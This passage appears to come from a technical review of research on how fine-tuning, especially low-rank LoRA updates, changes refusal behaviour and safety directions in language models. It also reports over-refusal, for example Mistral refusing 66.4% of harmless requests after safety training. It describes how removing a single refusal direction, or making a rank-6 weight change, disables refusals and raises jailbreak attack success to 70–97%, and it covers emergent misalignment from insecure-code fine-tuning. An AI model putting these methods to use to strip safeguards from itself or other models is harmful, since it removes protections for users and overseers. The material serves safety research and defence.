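However, the angle is a poor guide to safety. It shows that something about refusal changed, but not whether the model became more or less likely to refuse. In both models the direction turned further with the safety examples, yet attack success fell almost to zero. One side effect was that Mistral refused 66.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, up from 13.0%.

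Some measured rotation could come from the choice of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recomputed refusal directions from resampled prompts and mostly found cosines above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B. Prompt choice probably had little effect on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's measurements, because they used the same prompts before and after training. When they trained Llama to match the original model's outputs on the safety examples, the cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.995.

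Comparing directions at a fixed layer can also cause errors. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. A low cosine at the old layer may then overstate how much the model has lost.

### Guard models

The lowest reported cosine similarities come from guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 ordinary instructions, using rank-8 LoRA on a compressed copy of each model. At the last layer, the cosine similarity between the new direction and the original was 0.30 for WildGuard, 0.12 for LlamaGuard-3 and 0.00 for Granite Guardian.

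These figures are weak evidence about how far features usually move. Hossain and colleagues do not say which vectors the cosine compares. Granite Guardian also scored exactly zero for the distance between harmful and harmless requests and for two other measures of its internal structure. Its answers could no longer be classified at all. Hossain and colleagues attribute these results to safety being concentrated in a few directions, but a failed training run could produce the same zeros.

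The behavioural test used only 20 harmful prompts and identified refusals by searching the answers for keywords. LlamaGuard's refusal rate rose from 5% to 15% despite its low cosine, while WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the separation between harmful and harmless requests predicts behaviour better than the distance the activations moved.

### Separation along the original directions

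Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured separation on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, including general instructions, code and mathematics. This produced 138 models, 120 with rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices and 18 with full fine-tuning.

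They kept two directions from each original model fixed: the refusal direction at the last token before the answer begins, and a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request. They then measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along each direction, relative to the spread within each group.

In the 84 models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points, the refusal direction kept a median of 43% of its original separation, compared with 88% in the other models. The harmfulness direction kept all of its separation in both groups. The models still represented harmful requests as harmful, but this had less effect on the start of the answer.

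In the models with weakened refusal, the activations at the end of the request had typically moved by about half the original distance between harmful and harmless requests. The activations for both kinds of request evidently moved in ways that preserved the gap between them. The gap was less well preserved on requests from other datasets, where a harmfulness classifier fitted to the original model kept 84% of its separation.

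Two of the models allow a comparison of methods. Cao and colleagues applied a similar fixed classifier at the last token before the answer:

| Model | Separation kept after LoRA | Separation kept after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27–34% | 23–26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–53% | 32–41% |

The LoRA figures cover the runs that weakened refusal. Full fine-tuning had a larger effect, but LoRA's was most of that size even though it changed only the attention matrices. The learning rates differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. The measurements are correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether the change at the last token causes the weaker refusal.

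### Varying the rank

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B at different ranks on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. They compared the shift in the model's activations with a misalignment direction. They computed this direction in layers 49 to 53 by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones.

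At rank 1, the shift in activations had a cosine of 0.17 with the misalignment direction, and 10.4% of answers to general questions were misaligned. At rank 64, the cosine was 0.05 and 1.3% of answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning moved the activations further than rank 1 did, by 154 units compared with 88, but slightly away from the misalignment direction, with a cosine of −0.10. At most 0.75% of answers were misaligned in any of five full fine-tuning runs.

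Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the narrow coding habit separately, so it strengthens a broad tendency the model already has. They attribute the trend to how far each adapter trained as well as to its rank, because higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better.

The result may not generalise. The cosines come from one training run per setting. On a second set of answers they were negative at every rank, though still lowest for full fine-tuning. Smaller Qwen models showed little misalignment at any rank. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32B model on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of its answers were misaligned.

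### What sparse autoencoders could add

A mean difference can turn even if no underlying feature moves. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones by one unit along each of two perpendicular features. If fine-tuning removes the difference along the second, the mean difference turns by 45 degrees, although neither feature direction has moved.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of inputs distinguished by r features. It proves that the difference between the groups' mean activations recovers only one dimension of the r-dimensional space that the features span, however large the sample is. Measuring only how far this difference vector rotates can therefore miss changes elsewhere in the space.

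Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Comparing these directions before and after fine-tuning could in principle give a more detailed view. But an autoencoder trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned model's activations badly, and a newly trained one may learn different directions.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) varied the rank of LoRA adapters trained to compensate for an autoencoder's errors. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction makes a model worse at predicting text. Training adapters in the later layers removed between 30% and 55% of the extra error, and higher ranks removed more. The autoencoder's features stayed fixed because only the layers after it changed. Comparing the features at that layer before and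 after training would have shown no difference, even though the model now used them differently.

### A lower bound on unintended change

The results so far limit how far an update can move a feature, or measure how far it did. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a bound in the other direction: under certain conditions, fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs by at least some amount. They define spillover as half the mean squared change in those other outputs. With the model's outputs at their ordinary scale, the theorem gives

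spillover ≥ c(γ‖r₀‖/σ)²,

where c is a universal constant and

- r₀ lists the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training,
- σ is the most that a parameter change of length one can alter the outputs on those examples, to first order,
- γ is the least that a change of length one can alter the other outputs, again to first order, if it is a combination of the fine-tuning gradients.

The proof is simplest for a linear model. The parameters must move by at least ‖r₀‖/σ to correct errors of total size ‖r₀‖. Gradient descent moves them only along combinations of the fine-tuning gradients, and any such movement causes a root-mean-square change in the other outputs of at least γ times the distance moved. If ‖r₀‖ = 2, σ = 4 and γ = 0.3, the parameters must move by at least 0.5, and the other outputs change by at least 0.15.

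For nonlinear models, the theorem assumes squared-error loss, smooth gradients and initial errors small enough that the model behaves almost linearly throughout training. The fine-tuning examples must be few and their gradients linearly independent. The bound is useful only if γ is well above zero. It weakens as the number of examples grows because γ depends on the least disruptive combination of their gradients.

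Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear regression and small neural networks. Penalising parameter movement made the updates much smaller, but spillover remained large when the fine-tuning gradients overlapped strongly with the gradients for the other inputs. They did not test language models, so the theorem is only a possible explanation for the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning.

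The rank of a weight update does not appear in the bound, and in principle the bound could apply to LoRA, with the entries of A and B as the parameters. A lower rank would change both γ and σ, and would reduce the guaranteed spillover only if it lowered γ proportionally more than σ.

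## Whether refusal depends on only a few directions

In the open chat models that researchers have tested, removing a single direction from the activations can stop a model from refusing most harmful requests. The argument's third premise, that safety behaviour is spread over too many directions for a low-rank update to reach, is therefore false for refusal in these models. Several studies have found other directions that also control refusal, and most of the evidence suggests that the first direction has other uses too.

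### One direction can switch refusal off

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found one refusal direction for each model. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction largely stopped these refusals. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

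The link to low-rank updates is one line of algebra. Removing a unit direction u from everything that a weight matrix W outputs gives

(I − uuᵀ)W = W − u(uᵀW).

The subtracted matrix is the column u times the row uᵀW, so it has rank one. For the earlier matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0), removing u = (0, 1) replaces the second row with zeros. The input (1, 1), which used to go to (1, 3), now goes to (1, 0).

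A rank-one LoRA update can represent this change to a matrix exactly. Removing a component never makes an output longer, so the change cannot raise any singular value of W. It therefore adds no new singular value above the old spectrum, unlike the updates that create intruder dimensions. The algebra proves that a suitable low-rank update exists, but training might not find it.

Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics tests changed by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

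They also used a trained classifier to measure attack success on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another test set. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

| Model | Original model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
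| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Even without the direction, Llama 2 still resisted most of these requests when given its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. So something other than this direction must be able to produce safe behaviour in the model. But anyone who can edit a model's weights can also leave out the system prompt, so this is little protection against deliberate tampering.

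### How many ranks safety needs in Llama 2

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the weights of Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for the parts that matter for safety but not for general ability. For each weight matrix, they identified the output directions that contributed most when the model refused harmful requests and those that contributed most when it followed ordinary instructions. They then removed the part of the matrix that contributed to refusals and was perpendicular to the directions for ordinary instructions. They call each such direction a "rank".

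The safety-critical parts made up about 3% of the individual weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. In a matrix with 4,096 ranks, 2.5% is about 100 ranks, which is more than the 8 to 64 in many LoRA adapters but fewer than the 256 in the largest adapters from the experiments described earlier.

But an adapter doesn't need to cover all 100. In one setting, Wei and colleagues removed only the part of each matrix connected with its six most important safety directions. This is a change of rank at most 6, so a rank-8 LoRA update could make it exactly. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose to 71%. It was 97% when they added text designed to defeat refusals, and 91% when they took several samples under altered generation settings. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed at 58%.

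These success rates may be somewhat too high, because Wei and colleagues identified refusals by phrase matching, which counts incoherent text as a success. Their claim that general ability mostly survives holds better for the rank-6 change than for the removal of individual weights. Removing just under 3% of the weights brought attack success close to 100% in all three conditions, but they report only that accuracy stayed above 50%. Three of the six tests offer two options per question and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5% on average. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove more than a third of the model's margin over guessing.

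Wei and colleagues had to separate safety from general ability. When they removed the single most important direction for refusals without first excluding the directions that ordinary tasks used, accuracy fell to 38%, which is no better than guessing. The removed direction was evidently also necessary for the model to produce text at all.

Wei and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy in more than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's attention heads. Yet removing the isolated weights weakened safety more than removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers, for the same loss of general ability. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a much smaller part of the model than the part that contains information about harmfulness.

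### Other directions also control refusal

If one direction can switch refusal off, others may be able to do the same. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by gradient descent. They looked for cones, which are sets of directions of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the b vectors are perpendicular and every r in the set controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions they sampled worked poorly, especially in the smaller models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, also reports multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 3 models that reason at length before answering.

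Five perpendicular directions may involve fewer than five separate mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found two perpendicular refusal directions, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect one another in this way at any layer. They found several, and removing any one of them increased compliance more than removing a random direction did. Removing more of them together raised the attack success rate further, and removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the standard refusal direction.

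For the argument about LoRA, the number of directions matters less than whether they can substitute for one another. An update can stop refusal by blocking any one signal if refusal requires all of them at once, but it has to block every signal if each is enough by itself. The results for Gemma 2 2B fall somewhere in between, since each independent direction contributed to refusal but none accounted for all of it. But even blocking a five-dimensional space takes only a rank-five change to each matrix, which a rank-8 update can make, because the earlier identity extends to (I − UUᵀ)W, where the columns of U are the directions to remove.

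Safety training also seems to produce one main direction and several supporting ones. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and analysed how its activations had shifted. Removing the strongest direction of this shift at a late layer left the trained model unable to refuse. Removing a weaker direction at a middle layer stopped it from refusing one type of jailbreak but not others.

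Some of the variety comes from different kinds of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed most in their wording, with some directions producing warnings about harm and others producing statements that the model is not human or did not understand.

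Joad and colleagues also removed directions and tested the models on refusals from all the categories. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single category turned at most 14% of refusals into compliance. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised this to 81%, and the same test gave 70% in a Llama model and 87% in a Qwen model. The low single-category figures are hard to reconcile with their statement that removing the safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse. The mixture result agrees better with Arditi and colleagues, because it still involves removing only one direction.

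Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a clearer separation in the same Gemma model. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions, and found that the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Removing features associated with the harmful-request direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to reveal instructions at 100%. Removing features associated with the other direction reduced refusals to reveal instructions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. These percentages come from only 10 to 20 prompts per category. Each removal covered 250 sparse autoencoder features, so the experiment does not show that two single directions are responsible.

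Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) made the most direct count in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, adding or removing subspaces of one to five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. One dimension was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, and further dimensions brought little improvement. Different methods of computing the direction gave different directions, which worked about equally well. But when the prompt instructed the model to refuse everything, removing the safety-based directions had little effect. Even five dimensions computed for this general kind of refusal did not give reliable control. Llama went on refusing, and Qwen's answers became incoherent.

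A model can therefore refuse without relying on the direction that safety training uses. This may be related to the effect of Llama 2's system prompt, though Arditi and colleagues suspect that the prompt's content is not the whole explanation.

Recognising harm is also separate from refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues that found the same separation and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern after harmless fine-tuning.

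### The directions are not reserved for refusal

The drop on TruthfulQA suggests that the standard refusal direction also carries other information. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the drop by choosing a different direction. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the standard direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing one found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the gradient-descent direction, and attack success was similar. Part of the damage therefore came from features that the standard direction includes but the model does not need for refusing.

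*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that safe and unsafe images alike produced activations in Gemma 3 with a large component along the refusal direction. That component mostly reflected that the input was an image. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studied vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. A vector's alignment with the refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on attack success, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96.

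Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, make the broadest case that no directions are reserved for safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they computed the leading singular directions of the difference in weights between the base model and its aligned version. If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful fine-tuning than for useful fine-tuning.

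To test this, they fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then kept only the part of the weight update that lay in a chosen subspace. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full update raised accuracy on mathematics from 47% to 60% and the harmfulness score of its answers from 1.55 to 2.16 on a five-point scale. Keeping the half of the directions most important for alignment gave 55% and 1.80, while keeping a random half gave 52% and 1.68, so the alignment directions amplified both kinds of learning. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both halves gave 75% accuracy, but keeping the alignment directions led to slightly more harmful answers.

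Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the alignment directions as ones along which any change has a large effect on behaviour. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the weight changes it produces would not relate only to safety. They therefore repeated the tests with models they had trained only on safe answers, and reached the same conclusion.

They also compared the updates with one another. For each of two updates, they took the smallest number of leading output directions that held a chosen share of its squared Frobenius norm. Call these numbers k₁ and k₂, and let the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ be the directions. The overlap is

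‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. The numerator adds up the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger.

Random subspaces also overlap. In d dimensions, a unit vector has on average k₂/d of its squared length in a random k₂-dimensional subspace. For k₁ such vectors the total is k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ leaves

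max(k₁, k₂) / d.

For subspaces of 100 and 400 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 400/4,096, or about 0.10. This chance level approaches 1 as the subspaces grow to fill the space, so whether an overlap of 0.5 is large depends on how many directions the subspaces have.

All the overlaps between updates were above chance. The largest was between harmful fine-tuning and training on mathematics or, in the models trained only on safe answers, between the safety update and training on mathematics. If safety had its own subspace, one would expect alignment and harmful fine-tuning to overlap most, because they change safety in opposite directions.

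This is good evidence against a large subspace reserved for safety, but a single direction could still control refusal. If two updates each have 100 leading directions and share exactly one, that direction adds only 0.01 to their overlap. The projection tests are similarly coarse, since even the smallest subspace contained 1% of each matrix's directions, or about 15 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

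Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations, using mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in activation space, but the measure cannot establish this. Suppose every harmful prompt has the value +1 along some axis and every harmless prompt has −1. Both sets span the same line, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign along that axis separates them perfectly. Similarly, a refusal direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts even if it lies inside a subspace that the model uses for everything else.

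## How much safety training fits into a low-rank update

Ordinary refusal training fits into a low-rank update. In several reasoning models, rank-1 LoRA taught refusal about as well as full fine-tuning did and damaged reasoning less. Capacity theorems and training experiments also suggest that rank seldom limits what a model can learn from a safety dataset. It is less clear why LoRA damages reasoning less, and whether two models that refuse equally often have changed in the same way internally.

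### Ranks add up across layers

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked what rank LoRA needs to turn one network into another. The simplest case is a network of two square matrices with no nonlinear step between them, which computes W₂W₁x. Updates Δ₁ and Δ₂ change its overall map by

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁).

If both updates have rank R, each term on the right has rank at most R, so the overall change has rank at most 2R. Conversely, if the matrices involved are invertible, the two updates can produce any change of rank 2R exactly. To do this, split the change into two parts E₁ and E₂ of rank R, and set Δ₁ = W₂⁻¹E₁ and Δ₂ = E₂(W₁ + Δ₁)⁻¹. With L layers, the ranks add up to RL. For example, rank-16 updates to four such layers can reproduce any change of rank 64. If the desired change has a rank higher than RL, the smallest possible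 error in spectral norm is the (RL + 1)th singular value of that change.

Zeng and Lee then added nonlinear steps and allowed the bias terms to change too. They proved that, under mild conditions, LoRA can make a frozen fully connected network f match any smaller target network exactly if

rank ≥ width of f × (depth of the target / depth of f).

With rank-256 updates, a frozen network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 could match any two-layer network of the same width. For a transformer, a rank of half the embedding size is enough to match any other transformer of the same size, or rank 2,048 for an embedding size of 4,096. The transformer result leaves out skip connections, which create the residual stream in real models.

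These ranks are far higher than those of most adapters, but the theorem covers a much harder task than safety training. It applies even when the frozen network has random weights and LoRA has to supply everything the target network does. The required rank falls when the frozen and target networks are similar, because it depends on the rank of the difference between them. A chat model that refuses harmful requests and one that does not can be very similar in this sense, since removing a refusal direction takes only a rank-one change to each matrix involved.

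The theorem guarantees that a suitable update exists, but not that training will find it. In Zeng and Lee's experiments on nonlinear networks 16 units wide, though, gradient descent reached lower errors at small ranks than their constructed updates did, so the construction evidently uses more rank than necessary.

### How much data an adapter can absorb

Another way to estimate capacity is to compare the amount of information in the training data with the number of trainable parameters. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning, takes this approach. The company compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and tried a range of learning rates for each.

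On instruction-following and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA learned almost as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the more steps this took. After that point they kept improving, but more slowly.

Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and LoRA learned less when it adapted only the attention matrices. A higher rank fixed neither problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, although both had about a quarter of a billion parameters. Du and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado adapted only attention matrices when they measured changes in refusal, so their results may understate how much LoRA of the same rank can change refusal.

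Safety datasets are small relative to the storage capacity of even a rank-1 adapter. Thinking Machines estimates that a text dataset contains at most about one bit of information per token, and cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could store about 6 million bits. A safety dataset of 4,000 refusals, each 200 tokens long, would contain at most about 800,000 bits, and probably far fewer because refusals resemble one another. This is a rough estimate of storage capacity and does not show how easily training can use that capacity.

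### Rank in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning supplies even less information. In the policy-gradient methods that Thinking Machines used, the model writes an answer and receives a single score, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The score carries about one bit, however long the answer is. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, or 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. Consistent with this estimate, rank-1 LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. The argument may not apply to methods that learn more from each answer than its score.

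Rank can still affect how far reinforcement learning moves a model. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems at ranks from 4 to 128. They measured each trained model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer. This divergence grew with rank in all three families and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks up to 16, while accuracy hardly changed.

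On the Gemma model, rank-16 LoRA produced about a tenth as much divergence as full fine-tuning. Without the usual penalty on divergence, the reward under full fine-tuning fell to zero, while the reward under LoRA stayed just below 4, about the same as with the penalty.

Rottman and colleagues derived an upper bound on the divergence for a single-layer network, but it does not explain their measurements. The bound depends on rank through the factor (2√r + √d + √k)², where d and k are the dimensions of the matrix. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this factor grows by only 43% between rank 4 and rank 128. An exponential term magnifies the growth, but the bound could increase tenfold only if it were already about 400 at rank 4, where the measured divergence was well below 1. The derivation also assumes that A and B both start with random values, whereas B normally starts at zero. A simpler possible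 explanation is that the higher-rank updates were larger, because every rank was trained with the same learning rate. The results come from one random seed and runs of 300 steps.

A much more abrupt effect appeared when Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
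| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Larger batches did not prevent the collapse. Doubling the batch size, which also halved the number of training steps, reduced accuracy at rank 64 from 73.1% to 8.7%. A second random seed gave nearly the same figures. Sampling more answers per problem raised accuracy at rank 256 only to 6.6%.

*Structure Over Scale* attributes the collapse at rank 256 to a combination of rank, batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. An earlier abstract of the paper attributed it instead to degenerate solutions that earned the reward without coherent reasoning. High rank alone cannot explain the collapse, because full fine-tuning has no rank limit and reached 77.3% in the same set-up. The number of directions in use does not explain it either, since by Kazakov and Javat's measure the failed rank-256 update used about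 18 and the working rank-64 update about 14.

Thinking Machines had trained the same base model on problems from the same collection without this collapse. It chose the best learning rate for each rank, while Kazakov and Javat used the same training settings at every rank, so the collapse may be avoidable. But a developer who raises the rank to make room for more training, without changing anything else, could still find that the model learns almost nothing.

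### Rank-1 safety training for reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length often weakens its refusals, and restoring them usually removes some of the new reasoning ability. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried to avoid it in three DeepSeek-R1 models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their training data paired harmful requests with a one-sentence thought and a refusal.

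Full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model produced weight updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Random noise would have given a much higher figure (about 1,024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix), so the updates had some structure, but they were far from low-rank. This might suggest that safety training needs dozens of directions in each matrix.

The LoRA results contradict that conclusion. With rank-1 updates to the feed-forward matrices, the models were about as safe on 310 harmful requests as after full fine-tuning. They also kept most of their ability in mathematics, science and coding, though the largest model lost a little on coding. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the rank in this model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and accuracy on competition mathematics and nearly the best on science questions.

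An even smaller update worked almost as well. The model has 48 layers with three feed-forward matrices each, so the standard set-up made 144 rank-one changes. Adapting only one of the three matrices, the up-projection, in 16 middle layers reduced this to 16. This did as well on mathematics and science as adapting the up-projection in every layer, and only slightly worse on coding. Using 16 early or late layers gave a clearly worse trade-off. The high stable rank after full fine-tuning therefore shows how widely training spread its changes, most of which were probably unnecessary for refusal.

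LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods, but Thinking Machines and Biderman and colleagues both found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Relative to its best rate, LoRA was therefore trained much more gently, which could by itself have preserved more reasoning ability. Testing a checkpoint after every epoch reduces this problem, because the early checkpoints of full fine-tuning have also had less training. A full fine-tuning run at a lower learning rate would be a better control. The safety tests also left out jailbreaks.

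### A regression model of excess rank

To explain their results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a linear model that first learns a base task, which stands for reasoning, and then a new task, which stands for safety. The two tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions. The loss on the new task is

s²‖(W − Θ)P‖² + σ²‖W(I − P)‖²,

where the norms are Frobenius norms and

- Θ is the correct map for the new task,
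- P projects inputs onto the directions that matter for the new task,
- s is the strength of the inputs along those directions,
- σ is the strength of the noise along all other directions.

The first term rewards learning the new task. The second term penalises any response to the noise. The base task's weights respond only to directions that now contain noise, so full fine-tuning pushes them to zero. If it runs until the loss stops falling, it learns the new task perfectly and erases the base task.

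A rank-r update cannot erase everything. Suppose the new task needs rank r′ and its signal is strong enough. LoRA then spends r′ of its ranks on the new task and uses the remaining r − r′ to delete the strongest directions of the base task. Each of these holds at most the squared spectral norm of the base map, so by the definition of stable rank, the share of the base task that LoRA deletes is at most

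(r − r′) / (stable rank of the base map).

For example, if the new task needs only rank 1 and the developer chooses rank 8, the excess rank is 7. A base task with a stable rank of 100 would then lose at most 7%, but one with a stable rank of 10 could lose up to 70%. If the chosen rank is too low, the model cannot fit the new task. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the existing ability is complex.

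Simulations gave the same pattern. For a new task with a stable rank of 1.2, no update rank worked well for both tasks when the base task's stable rank was also 1.2. A narrow range of update ranks worked when the base task's stable rank was 15.5, and a wide range worked when it was 118.5.

The theory describes fully converged training, but erasure can be slow in this model. Under full fine-tuning, the new task's error shrinks at a rate proportional to s², while the old weights shrink at a rate proportional to σ². If σ is a tenth of s, erasing the base task takes about a hundred times as long as learning the new one. Real safety training lasts a few epochs and may stop long before this forgetting matters. The claim that reasoning has a high stable rank is also an assumption, based on intuition about how complex reasoning is.

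### LoRA as a safety patch for chat models

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for LoRA in ordinary chat models. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. For full fine-tuning, they also tried adding 12,000 general examples, which developers often do to protect a model's other abilities. The LoRA adapters had rank 8 and were trained only on the safety data.

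The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and accuracy on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Model and training | Attack success | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Full, safety and general data | 16.25% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
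| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| Full, safety and general data | 15.30% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

In Llama, LoRA stopped almost as many jailbreaks as full fine-tuning and barely reduced mathematics performance. In Qwen, it preserved mathematics performance equally well but let through noticeably more jailbreaks. Mistral-7B was similar to Qwen, with attack success falling from 56.70% to 7.15% under LoRA and to zero under full fine-tuning.

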